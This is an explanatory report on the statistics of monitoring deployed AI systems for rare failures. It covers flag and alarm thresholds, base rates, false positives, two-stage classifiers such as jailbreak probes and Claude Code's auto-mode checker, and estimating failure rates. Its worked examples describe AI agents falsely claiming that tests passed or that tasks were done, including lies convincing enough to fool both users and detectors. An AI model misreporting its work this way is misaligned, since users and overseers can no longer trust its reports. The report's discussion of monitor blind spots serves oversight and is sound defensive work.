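# Alarm thresholds and false alarms when monitoring AI systems for rare failures

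## Flags, alarms and the arithmetic of rare events

Companies that run AI systems for the public monitor the traffic for failures, meaning conversations in which the system did something its operator has defined as unacceptable, such as explaining how to build a weapon or claiming that an unfinished task is done. A conversation here is either one exchange between a user and an AI system or one run of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with software tools. Reviewers cannot read every conversation, so an automated detector first scores each one for one kind of failure. The detector is either a classifier or a second AI model acting as judge. Some detectors look for a risk on the user's side, such as a plan for an attack, and the same statistics apply to them.

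The word "alarm" often covers two decisions: a detector's mark on one conversation, which this report calls a flag, and a statistical decision that the rate of failures has changed, which it calls an alarm. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes going from the first to the second as a move from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" Companies do both kinds of work. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run side by side, each detecting one type of harm so that the company can act on a conversation or an account, and a separate effort to measure how common particular harms are.

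A false flag marks a harmless conversation, which wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time or gets an innocent user blocked. A false alarm sends engineers looking for a fault that does not exist, and they may withdraw a good model update because of it. A detector can also miss a failure, and a chart can miss a change or show it late. A detector flags a conversation when the conversation's score exceeds one threshold, and a chart raises an alarm when a statistic exceeds another. Choosing the flag threshold well does not make up for a badly chosen alarm threshold.

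### From one conversation to an alarm

All the worked examples use a hypothetical service that handles 100 million conversations a day. Its AI system fails in one conversation per million, or about 100 times a day. The numbers are round for convenience.

Suppose a user of this service asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent reports that the repaired program passed its tests, although the agent never ran them. The detector gives the run a score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the threshold for flags at 0.90, so the run is flagged and goes to a human reviewer, who reads it and confirms the failure. At the end of the day, the operator counts 104 confirmed failures and plots that number on a chart against a baseline (the daily count taken as normal) of 100. The operator raises an alarm only at 125 or more, so does not raise one that day. Both the flag and the decision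 not to raise an alarm were correct, because the run had failed but the service's failure rate was about normal.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a closer look or can be dismissed. A system may have several thresholds for flags. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes delaying a response for extra checks when a user may be breaking the rules, and blocking the user when confidence in a violation is high. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) proposes sending reviewers both uncertain and low-scoring cases, and storing the language, topic, model configuration and prompt version with every failure. Those details help people later find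 out why a count has risen.

Some harms cannot be identified from a single conversation. Anthropic explains that it also summarises many interactions together because a request to click a button on a website, for example, may come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. For such harms, the unit to count is the account or the campaign.

### The errors of a flag

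Three numbers describe how well a detector performs. Sensitivity is the share of conversations with the failure that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of conversations without the failure that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. These definitions come from medical testing, where precision is called "positive predictive value" and researchers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

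*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) explains these measures with a blood test for prostate cancer in 2,162 men, treating biopsy results as the truth. At the chosen cutoff, the test was positive for 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It was also positive for 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, a false-positive rate of 84%. Of the 1,889 positive results, 489 were correct, so precision was 26%. A lower cutoff raised sensitivity to 99.6% and the false-positive rate to 97%. A higher one reduced the false-positive rate to 43%, but sensitivity fell to 72%. Moving the cutoff reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better test.

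With AI systems, the cutoff also determines how much people have to read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a simple detector for "false successes", runs in which an agent claims to have done a task that it did not do. Sending the most suspicious 5% of runs to reviewers caught 51% of the false successes. Sending 10% caught 72%, but half of the runs sent were not false successes. For the same amount of reading, the best AI judge in the comparison caught 13%. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes, which makes them about 70,000 times as common as failures on the hypothetical service. Precision depends on this base rate, the true share of conversations that contain the failure. At a base rate of one in a million, even a good detector can have very low precision.

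Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are steadier, and Monaghan and colleagues treat them as more or less fixed properties of a test. That is optimistic for AI traffic. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In a trial on several hundred synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and had no false positives. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about the news when events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons. A few hundred test prompts could hardly have ruled out such errors. If an operator charts raw flags rather than confirmed failures, a busy week of news can raise the count even if the AI system's behavior hasn't changed.

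### Why daily counts vary

Even if nothing changes, the hypothetical service will not have exactly 100 failures every day. Assume that each conversation fails with a chance of one in a million, independently of all the others. The number of failures in a day then follows, to a very good approximation, the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

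P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. This follows from the binomial distribution, in which n independent trials with probability p have mean np and variance np(1 − p). When p is one in a million, 1 − p is so close to 1 that the variance is almost exactly np. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the fluctuation, is therefore the square root of the mean. A count that averages 100 a day typically varies by about 10, and about 95% of ordinary days fall between 80 and 120.

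For a rarer kind of failure, with an average of 4 cases a day, the standard deviation is 2, which is 50% of the mean instead of 10%. By chance alone, about one day in 20 has 8 or more cases, at least double the usual number, and about one day in 55 has none. A doubling from 100 to 200 would be a rise of ten standard deviations, which would be obvious without a statistical test.

This still holds with an imperfect detector. If the detector catches 80% of failures and reviewers confirm every catch, the confirmed count also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 9.

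The Poisson formula is inaccurate when failures in different conversations are linked. A user who finds a trick that works will use it again, and a broken tool can ruin every agent run for an hour. If failures came in bursts of four, with an average of 25 bursts a day, the service would still average 100 failures a day, but the standard deviation would be 20 instead of 10. An operator who set the alarm threshold with the Poisson formula would then get far more false alarms than planned.

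### Deciding that a rate has changed

The methods for this decision come from factory inspection. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, an engineer and physicist at Bell Labs, introduced charts that plot measurements of a manufacturing process over time against two limits. Inspectors look for a special cause only when a point falls outside the limits.

Suppose the hypothetical service has 125 failures in one day. The *null hypothesis* is the explanation being tested, here that the true rate is still 100 a day. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that explanation is true. For a count of 125 or more, it is 0.009, or about one ordinary day in 114. When a p-value is small, either the explanation is wrong or something unlikely has happened (Stark, 2016).

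The operator cannot tell from the number which of the two it was. In particular, 0.009 is not the probability that the rate is unchanged, as Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) stress on behalf of the American Statistical Association in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. People often get this wrong. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including people with a substantial statistical education. The mistake matters for monitoring because most alarms can be false even when every one has a p-value below 0.01. An operator who checks every day and raises an alarm at 125 gets about three false alarms a year. If the true rate rises once a year, roughly three alarms in four are false.

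Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind the calculation at once. A count of 125 may mean that the AI system got worse, but it may also mean that failures come in bursts, that traffic grew, or that reviewers became stricter. A small p-value also doesn't make a change important. The service has about 36,500 failures a year, with a standard deviation of 191, so a 2% rise (730 more) would be nearly four standard deviations above the expected count, even though it adds only two failures a day.

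*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size, so a figure for power is meaningful only if that size is stated. With the alarm threshold at 125, power on any one day is 98% if the true rate has risen to 150, but only 34% if it has risen to 120. The absence of an alarm is therefore good evidence against a large rise but weak evidence against a small one.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed count under one explanation divided by its probability under another. A count of 125 failures in a day is about 16 times as probable if the true rate is 120 a day as it is if the rate is 100. It is only about twice as probable at a rate of 150 as at 100, because 125 would be a surprisingly low count at the higher rate. A day with 100 failures is evidence against an increase to 120, since that count is about six times as probable if the rate is still 100.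 When days are independent, their ratios multiply, so daily evidence too weak to act on can add up over a week.

For a single flag, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. In a medical example in *TRIAGE*, a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.125 has a likelihood ratio of 6.4, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 6.4.

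### The price of fewer false alarms

Xie writes the moment of an alarm as τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t > b}, the first time t at which a statistic W, calculated from everything observed so far, exceeds a threshold b. Raising b makes false alarms rarer. It also makes real alarms later, and if the change does not last, the chart may miss it altogether. For the hypothetical service, with an alarm that depends only on the latest day's count, the exchange looks like this when the true rate rises from 100 to 120:

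| Alarm when the day's count reaches | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm on each day after the rise | Average wait for the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 13 days | 69% | 1.5 days |
| 125 | 114 days | 34% | 3 days |
| 135 | 5½ years | 9% | 11 days |

Which of the three rows is best depends on how the operator responds to an alarm. An operator who has someone spend an hour looking at the day's failures can tolerate the first. One who suspends a feature, which is among the responses Xie lists, would probably want the last, and would have to accept about 220 extra failures before the alarm comes.

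This trade-off is unavoidable when the data is fixed. Better use of the data can make it less severe. Cumulative-sum charts, for example, carry evidence over from one day to the next. More data also helps, but it takes time to collect. Over a week the service expects 700 failures with a standard deviation of 26, and a rise to 120 a day brings the total to 840, more than five standard deviations higher. For the rarer failure, with 4 cases a day, the same 20% rise adds less than one case a day, and the expected excess takes about eight weeks to reach even three standard deviations.

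## How low base rates produce mostly false flags

An operator can chart confirmed failures only after reviewers find them among the flags, and most flags are false when the base rate is one in a million.

Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Among N conversations, pN contain a failure, and the detector flags a share s of them. The other (1 − p)N contain none, and the detector flags a share f of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels:

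precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a failure into the probability of a failure given a flag.

The hypothetical service has 100 failures among 100 million conversations a day. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones a day, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be correct. If the false-positive rate were 1 in 100,000, there would be about 1,000 false flags, and about 8% of all flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in 10 million, slightly below the base rate of 1 in a million.

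A flag from the first of these detectors is still strong evidence of a failure. Its likelihood ratio is 900, so it raises the probability of a failure from one in a million to about one in 1,100. A failure remains unlikely after the flag because the base rate is so low.

Raising sensitivity barely improves precision. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every failure would have a precision of 9% instead of 8%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 in a million at the original sensitivity would raise precision to 47%.

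### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The same problem arose in computer security long before AI companies faced it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that searches a computer system's logs for signs of an attack. He imagined a small installation that each day writes a million log records and suffers two attacks, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000 records, 20 times that of the hypothetical AI service.

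In Axelsson's example, 66% of flags are correct if the detector has perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, 58% are correct. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct, even with perfect sensitivity. Axelsson assumed the number of attacks, but most flags would still be false with ten times as many, because the 2% would rise only to 17%.

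If each attack's ten records count as one event, the 2% case means about 100 false flags a day, which one person could perhaps review. Axelsson worried that the person would stop taking the flags seriously and dismiss the correct ones too. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that supports him. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user to approve each command. The experimenters showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a session of such requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but that alone does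 not explain the decline.

Axelsson also compared his requirement with published test results for intrusion detectors. A few came close, but several had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. He concluded that engineers should judge the number of false flags against the number of attacks they expect to find, rather than the amount of harmless traffic.

### Why accuracy and area under the curve mislead

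*Accuracy* is the share of all conversations that a detector classifies correctly. On the hypothetical service, a program that never flags anything misclassifies 100 conversations a day, so its accuracy is 99.9999%. The detector with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1% misclassifies about 100,000, so its accuracy is lower, at 99.9%, even though it catches most of the failures that the program misses.

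Researchers often use the *area under the curve*, a measure that does not depend on the base rate. They plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and calculate the area under it. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

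The trouble is that the area averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Consider two detectors:

- Detector A gives 60% of failures a higher score than any harmless conversation, and scores the remaining 40% at random. Its area is 0.80.
- Detector B gives every failure a higher score than 99% of harmless conversations, but a lower score than the remaining 1%. Its area is 0.99.

Detector A finds 60 failures a day with no false flags, while Detector B finds none until the operator accepts a million false flags. False-positive rates up to 1 in 100,000 take up only a hundred-thousandth of the horizontal axis, so a detector's performance in that range barely affects the area under the ROC curve. Axelsson drew only the part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 0.01% for the best detectors in his comparison.

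Sensitivity at a stated, very low false-positive rate is a more useful figure, but measuring it takes a lot of data. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about a million harmless conversations to see ten false flags.

### How common risky conversations are

Real base rates vary a great deal by category. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of risk among people who use its chatbot, ChatGPT:

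| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 31% for the suicide category and 8% for psychosis or mania, counted by message. These error rates are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish those of its own detectors. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges a trade-off between precision and recall (another name for sensitivity), which means it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000,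 where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. One in 10,000 is also OpenAI's estimate for the share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania.

The estimates are therefore sensitive to small detection errors. A false-positive rate of only 0.01% would produce about as many false flags as there are messages with signs of psychosis or mania, so an uncorrected count of flags would be about double the true number. OpenAI warns that its figures may change substantially as its definitions and methods develop.

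These figures count risky conversations, not failures of the AI system, since ChatGPT may respond well to a user who expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish how often they occur in ordinary traffic. The updated model met OpenAI's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but these were designed to be difficult. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) likewise explains that its error rates do not represent average traffic, because the tests were built around cases that existing models handled badly. If ChatGPT responded badly to a hypothetical 1% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, such failures would occur in one in a million messages overall.

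### Many messages, one user

OpenAI's shares of users are three to seven times its shares of messages, partly because one such message in a week is enough for a user to count. False flags add up in the same way, only faster. If a detector wrongly flags each harmless message with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that a harmless user gets at least one false flag in n messages is

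1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 0.1%, this is 9.5% for a user who sends 100 messages and 63% for one who sends 1,000.

In the psychosis or mania example, suppose that everyone sends 100 messages a week and that the detector's errors are independent. Counting users instead of messages raises the base rate sevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.07%, but it raises the false-positive rate 95-fold. Even if the detector caught every affected user, fewer than 1% of the users it flagged would be true cases, compared with 8% of flagged messages. In practice, the errors are not independent. A detector that mistakes a crime writer's drafts for plans will do so repeatedly, so fewer users are falsely flagged than this calculation implies, but each of them is flagged more often.

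Errors accumulate over an agent's actions in the same way. In auto mode, Claude Code uses a classifier instead of the user to approve actions, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, a run with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic limits the disruption from each error by giving the agent the reason for the block and having it try another approach. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure includes correct blocks.

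An operator can also require several flags before acting against a user, or judge a user's messages together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the second approach for some serious risks. A model writes short notes on safety-relevant facts from earlier conversations, and ChatGPT uses the notes to interpret a later request that would look harmless on its own.

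### Screening in two stages

Operators can remove many false flags by running a second detector on only the conversations the first one flagged. Suppose the first detector on the hypothetical service has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so each day it flags 95 failures and a million harmless conversations. The second detector has the same sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it keeps 90 of the failures and 1,000 of the harmless conversations. Together, the two detectors have a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and a precision of 8%. The second detector alone would have a precision of about 0.1%.

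The cost saving is just as important. The second detector examines only 1% of the traffic, so even if it costs 100 times as much per conversation as the first, it only doubles the total cost.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Many of the conversations that the first detector wrongly flags will be novels about poisoners, history essays on weapons or exercises from security courses, and whatever misled the first detector may mislead the second. If the second detector wrongly flags 1% of these conversations instead of 0.1%, 10,000 false flags remain and precision falls to 0.9%. In the worst case, the first detector flags every harmless conversation that the second would flag. All 100,000 of the second detector's false flags then remain, and the first stage saves money without improving precision.

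Shared misses are less of a problem. The pair flags a failure only if both detectors do, so its sensitivity is highest, at 95%, when they miss the same failures.

Giving two detectors different evidence can make their errors less alike. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Anthropic's models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The first stage is a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model that reads the text, and the system combines both scores. The scores of the probe and a text-reading classifier were less correlated than those of two text-reading classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks. However, Cunningham and colleagues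 measured this correlation on jailbreak attempts, so the result applies to shared misses, not shared false flags.

The two stages of Claude Code's auto mode differ much less. The first gives a quick yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second receives the same input but reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, so about one in 21 of the first stage's false flags remained. The share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

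*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports simulations in which several intrusion detection systems used one of Google's Gemini models to check what earlier stages had flagged. This reduced false flags, but the share of attacks detected also fell, from 53% to between 30% and 41%. A different design gave the model fewer false flags to check and more evidence about each attack. With Gemini 4 as the final stage, it removed 56% to 75% of the remaining false flags without losing any attacks that the earlier stages had found.

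A second stage can catch failures that the first would have missed, as well as reject false flags. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe flags or passes the clear cases, and a language model decides the uncertain ones, including some that the probe alone would have let through. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

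### False-positive rates that developers have published

Published rates are hard to compare because developers count different things. The first version of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), has the highest production-traffic rate Anthropic has published for this type of system. The Gemini figure below is for the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments.

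| Source | What the developers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Additional refusals in production traffic | 0.38% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | All flagged queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | 0.05% |
| Anthropic | Harmless actions blocked in employees' use of Claude Code | 0.4% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Harmless coding prompts flagged, including samples of user traffic | 0.7% |

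The 0.05% is the share of live traffic that the classifier flagged, correctly or not, while running without blocking anything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The difference matters little for estimating the false-positive rate, which cannot be much above 0.05% because almost all traffic is harmless. But precision can't be estimated from the flag rate alone, because most of the flags could be correct or almost none.

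False-positive rates also vary widely between types of request, which an average hides. The detectors that Kramár and colleagues tested, which included probes and language models, wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.9% of ordinary coding prompts. They wrongly flagged 5% to 26% of harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a famous breach worked. This gap was partly deliberate, because the researchers weighted false flags on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as those on the cybersecurity requests when setting the probes' thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers* found a similar gap in chemistry, with false-positive rates of 1.5% on one set of exam-style questions and 26% on a much harder set, although larger classifiers generally did better.

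The overall flag rate therefore depends on who uses the service. The selected Gemini probe flagged 6.7% of the harmless cybersecurity requests. If such requests made up 1% of traffic, they would add 0.067 percentage points to the flag rate, more than the entire rate Cunningham and colleagues measured.

Half the flags on the hypothetical service would be correct at a rate of 9 in 10 million. Even the lowest rate in the table is more than 500 times that. The classifiers in the table look for other harms, whose true base rates are unknown. If a detector for the hypothetical service's failures flagged 0.05% of conversations, reviewers would have to read 50,000 flags a day, and at most 100 of them could be correct.

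## Estimating a failure rate with an imperfect detector

Because most flags are false, the share of conversations flagged overstates the failure rate. On the hypothetical service, using the detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it would be about a thousand times too high. The flagged share is also a poor guide to changes in the failure rate. If failures doubled, it would rise by less than 0.1% of its value, which is smaller than its ordinary daily variation.

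Missed failures lower the flagged share, but when failures are rare they matter much less than false flags, because misses can at most hide every case while false flags can inflate the estimate by any factor. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which estimates the share of views on Pinterest, an image-sharing site, that go to rule-breaking content.

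### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An operator who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them. The flagged share q is the denominator of the precision formula, with the same base rate p, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f:

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for an AI system's failure rate, provided the detector flags a larger share of failures than of harmless conversations.

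Correcting the flag rate for the detector's errors works well when failures are common. Suppose that 5% of conversations contain a failure and that the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It flags 5.9% of conversations, and the correction recovers the true rate: (5.9 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 5%. If the operator measured the sensitivity on 100 failures and the false-positive rate on 1,000 harmless conversations, the estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.6 percentage points.

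The formula is too imprecise to be useful for the failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Suppose the operator measures the 0.1% false-positive rate on one million harmless conversations. The expected number of false flags is 1,000, with a standard deviation of 32, so the standard error of f is about 32 per million, about thirty times the true failure rate. If the detector flags 1,032 of them, the corrected estimate is minus 35 per million, or about minus 3,500 failures a day. Almost half of such tests would produce a negative estimate. The correction still reduces the typical error from 1,000 per million to 35, but that is far larger than the true rate of 1 per million.

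Enlarging the test reduces the error only slowly. The operator would need about 1.2 billion harmless conversations to bring the standard error down to the true failure rate. The operator cannot use ordinary traffic for this test, because it contains the failures that the operator is trying to count. Even if the operator knew f exactly, the number of false flags would vary by about 316 from day to day, compared with 90 correct flags. And f is unlikely to stay constant. A rise from 0.1000% to 0.1001% would add 100 false flags a day, which would raise the formula's daily estimate by 111 failures.

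The approximate variance shows where the trouble comes from:

Var(estimate of p) ≈ [Var(q) + (1 − p)²·Var(f) + p²·Var(s)] / (s − f)²

When p is tiny, the p² factor makes uncertainty about sensitivity contribute almost nothing to the absolute error, but no such factor reduces the contribution from uncertainty about f. Dobi and colleagues therefore concentrate their checks on harmless content. They publish the uncorrected figure by default and apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. There is a case for not always correcting, because the correction can make an estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner in which the corrected estimate sometimes had a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

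### Choosing which conversations to read

Human reviewers can remove the false flags directly, which makes the false-positive rate irrelevant. The operator then has to decide what they should read.

A random audit estimates the failure rate without a detector. Reviewers read randomly chosen conversations and calculate the share that contain failures. If one conversation in a million contains a failure, they would have to read ten million to expect ten failures. At three minutes each, that would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, and the estimate would have a standard error of 32% of the rate.

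Reading a random sample of flags takes far less work than reading random conversations. Reviewers can expect to find nine failures in 10,000 flags, nearly as many as in ten million random conversations. Multiplying the share of correct flags by the total number of flags gives the number of failures the detector caught, but this audit leaves out the failures the detector missed. If users began triggering the failure in a new way that the detector flagged only half as often, confirmed failures could stay at 90 a day while the true number doubled.

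Stratified sampling covers both flagged and unflagged conversations. The operator divides the traffic into groups, or strata, by detector score, samples the high-scoring groups more heavily, and weights each failure found by the number of conversations that each reviewed one represents. With N_h conversations in group h, of which reviewers read n_h and find k_h failures, the estimated total is the sum of k_h · N_h / n_h over all groups. Here is one way to spend 100,000 reviews, assuming that most of the ten missed failures have fairly high scores:

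| Group | Conversations per day | Failures among them | Conversations read | Failures expected in the sample | Weight of each failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,090 | 90 | 20,000 | 18 | 5 |
| Unflagged, high score | 1 million | 8 | 50,000 | 0.4 | 20 |
| All others | 98.9 million | 2 | 30,000 | 0.0006 | 3,300 |

The standard error is about 85 failures a day. A random audit of the same size has a standard error of 316 and would need about 1.4 million reviews to match the stratified sample. However, most of the stratified sample's standard error comes from rare jumps in the estimate. On almost every day, reviewers find nothing in the last group, and the estimate falls within about 25 of 98. On roughly one day in 1,650, they find a failure there, and the estimate jumps by 3,300. The estimate is correct on average only because of these jumps, so in practice the operator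 measures the top two groups and relies on an assumption about the third.

Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version of this plan. They draw each item with a probability that rises with its views and with its score from a separate risk model, then weight each sampled item by the inverse of that probability. In production, rule-breaking items were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples based on views alone. In a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%, using the score narrowed the confidence interval (the range of plausible values for the true rate) by 46%. With much heavier reliance on the score, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate reliance, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

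This approach gives an unbiased estimate even when the score is poor. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate remained correct on average. With the Rogan-Gladen formula, an unnoticed change in the detector's accuracy biases the estimate.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend the more cautious plan of giving each group reviews in proportion to its size. Giving some groups extra reviews reduced the error in some of their datasets but could increase it when the scores were confident but human judgements varied. Their advice suits common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer, but on the hypothetical service it would send only about 100 of 100,000 reviews to the flagged conversations.

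### The failures that the detector misses

Sensitivity is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The detector misses ten failures a day among almost 100 million unflagged conversations, so reviewers would have to read about ten million of those conversations to expect to find one. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within about 3 percentage points takes about 100 failures found without the detector's help. To find that many through a random audit, reviewers would have to read about 100 million conversations.

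A smaller audit can be falsely reassuring. If the detector missed 500 failures a day instead of ten, its sensitivity would be only 15%, yet a random sample of 100,000 unflagged conversations would still contain no failures 61% of the time.

Operators therefore estimate sensitivity indirectly. They can write test conversations that contain the failure and count how many the detector flags, but this measures sensitivity only to failures that somebody thought of. They can also check the detector against user complaints. If users report 50 failures and the detector had flagged 40 of them, its sensitivity appears to be 80%. This estimate is reliable only if users are equally likely to report the failures that the detector catches and those it misses. For example, an agent's convincing lie about its test results may well fool both the user and the detector. On Pinterest, estimated rates of rule-breaking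 content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

A wrong sensitivity causes a proportionate error in the estimate. An operator who confirms 90 failures and assumes 90% sensitivity estimates a total of 100. If the sensitivity is really 45%, the true total is 200. That error is serious, but much smaller than the errors that an uncertain false-positive rate causes in the Rogan-Gladen formula.

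### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that uses human labels to estimate the detector's average error, without estimating its sensitivity and false-positive rate separately. Suppose a failure occurs in 5% of conversations and the detector flags 5.9% of them. The operator has machine labels for one million conversations and human labels for another 1,000 chosen at random from the same traffic.

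1. The detector labels the million conversations and flags 5.9%.
2. Reviewers find failures in 5.3% of their sample. The detector flags 6.4% of the same sample, so its average error there is 1.1 percentage points.
3. The operator subtracts this error from the detector's overall figure: 5.9 − 1.1 = 4.8%.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 5.3%, because the sample happened to contain more failures than usual. The operator can tell that the sample was unusual because the detector flagged a larger share of it than of the traffic as a whole.

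Let D be 1 if the detector flags a conversation and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if people judge it a failure. With N machine-labelled conversations and n human-labelled ones, the variance is

Var(estimate) = Var(D) / N + Var(D − Y) / n

The first term is close to zero when N is large, and the second is small when the detector and the reviewers rarely disagree. In this example, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.69 using the human labels alone. To get a standard error of 0.54 points without the detector, reviewers would have to read about 1,640 conversations instead of 1,000.

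A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the detector counts. It starts from the human figure and adds λ times the difference between the detector's two flagged shares:

estimate = 5.3 + λ · (5.9 − 6.4)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the detector, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about two-thirds, which gives an estimate of 5.0% with a standard error of 0.48 percentage points. When N is very large, the variance at the best λ is (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y) / n, where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine labels.

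In theory, PPI++ with the best λ is never worse than using the human labels alone, but the operator has to estimate λ from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ then does better only if the correlation exceeds a minimum that depends on the sample size. For normally distributed data, the minimum is 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.1 for 100 human labels. The detector must also not have been trained on the human labels. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), training a predictor on the same data used to correct it makes its errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow.

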